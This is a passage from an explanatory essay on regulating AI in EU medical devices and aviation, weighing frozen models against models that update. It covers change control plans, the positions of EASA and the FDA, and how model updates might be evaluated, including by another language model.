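Under European device law, a significant change to a medical device can currently require a new assessment, even if the AI Act allows the change. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cost and paperwork often lead manufacturers to sell a static model. In December 2025 the Commission proposed adding change plans to the device rules, but the proposal was still under negotiation in late August 2026. The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit the AI Act's requirements where device law protects patients equally well, and the Commission must adopt the necessary acts by 2 August 2027. Until these matters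 are settled, manufacturers can't rely on an exemption in one law to satisfy the other.

### Reasons to freeze and reasons to adapt

Aviation has taken the strictest position, excluding models that learn in use. In its 2020 AI roadmap, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) said that software that learns in real time during operation is very hard to assure, because it keeps changing, and is incompatible with current certification processes. Its 2024 guidance on machine learning covered only models that developers train beforehand and freeze for approval. The committee drafting the joint industry standard SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 set the same limit for the first edition. A manufacturer can still retrain a model on the ground and seek approval for the new version.

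There is a good case for freezing the model. Every aircraft with the same approved software has the same model, so investigators can reproduce a failure and engineers can correct it across the fleet. Tests and proofs continue to apply to the model that is flying. An attacker also can't alter the weights by feeding the system misleading data in flight. But a frozen model can't adapt to drift, which may be acceptable for a system that recognises runways and less so for one that classifies a changing disease.

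Freyer and colleagues make the opposite case for medicine, where changes in patients, practice and equipment gradually erode a static model's accuracy. This agrees with what researchers have measured in frozen models. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* also argues that static validation is insufficient because AI models evolve as they meet new data, but this is true only of models that are allowed to update. A frozen model becomes less accurate because the data change while it stays the same. Adaptation doesn't always help either, as the collapse of Tent showed. The case for permitting tested updates is stronger than the case for letting a device learn freely.

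Researchers disagree about how much change these plans can cover. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) describes them as the central regulatory mechanism for everything from ordinary fine-tuning to medical agents that improve themselves. Freyer and colleagues think that the plans don't accommodate open-ended adaptation, because a manufacturer has to anticipate the changes when it applies. The FDA's request for a limited number of specific, testable modifications supports the second view, since a manufacturer can hardly list in advance the tools that an agent will write for itself.

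A regulator could respond by approving the test without specifying the changes, but the test would then have to detect every relevant kind of harm. For generative AI, some manufacturers may want another language model to do the grading. According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), an FDA discussion paper from the same year suggests that manufacturers could benchmark modified devices again, and raises the question of how to evaluate a machine that supervises another. The FDA paper doesn't specify what evidence is needed for an update selected by a language model. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* proposes an independent clinical evaluation of each such update, even when an authorised plan covers it.
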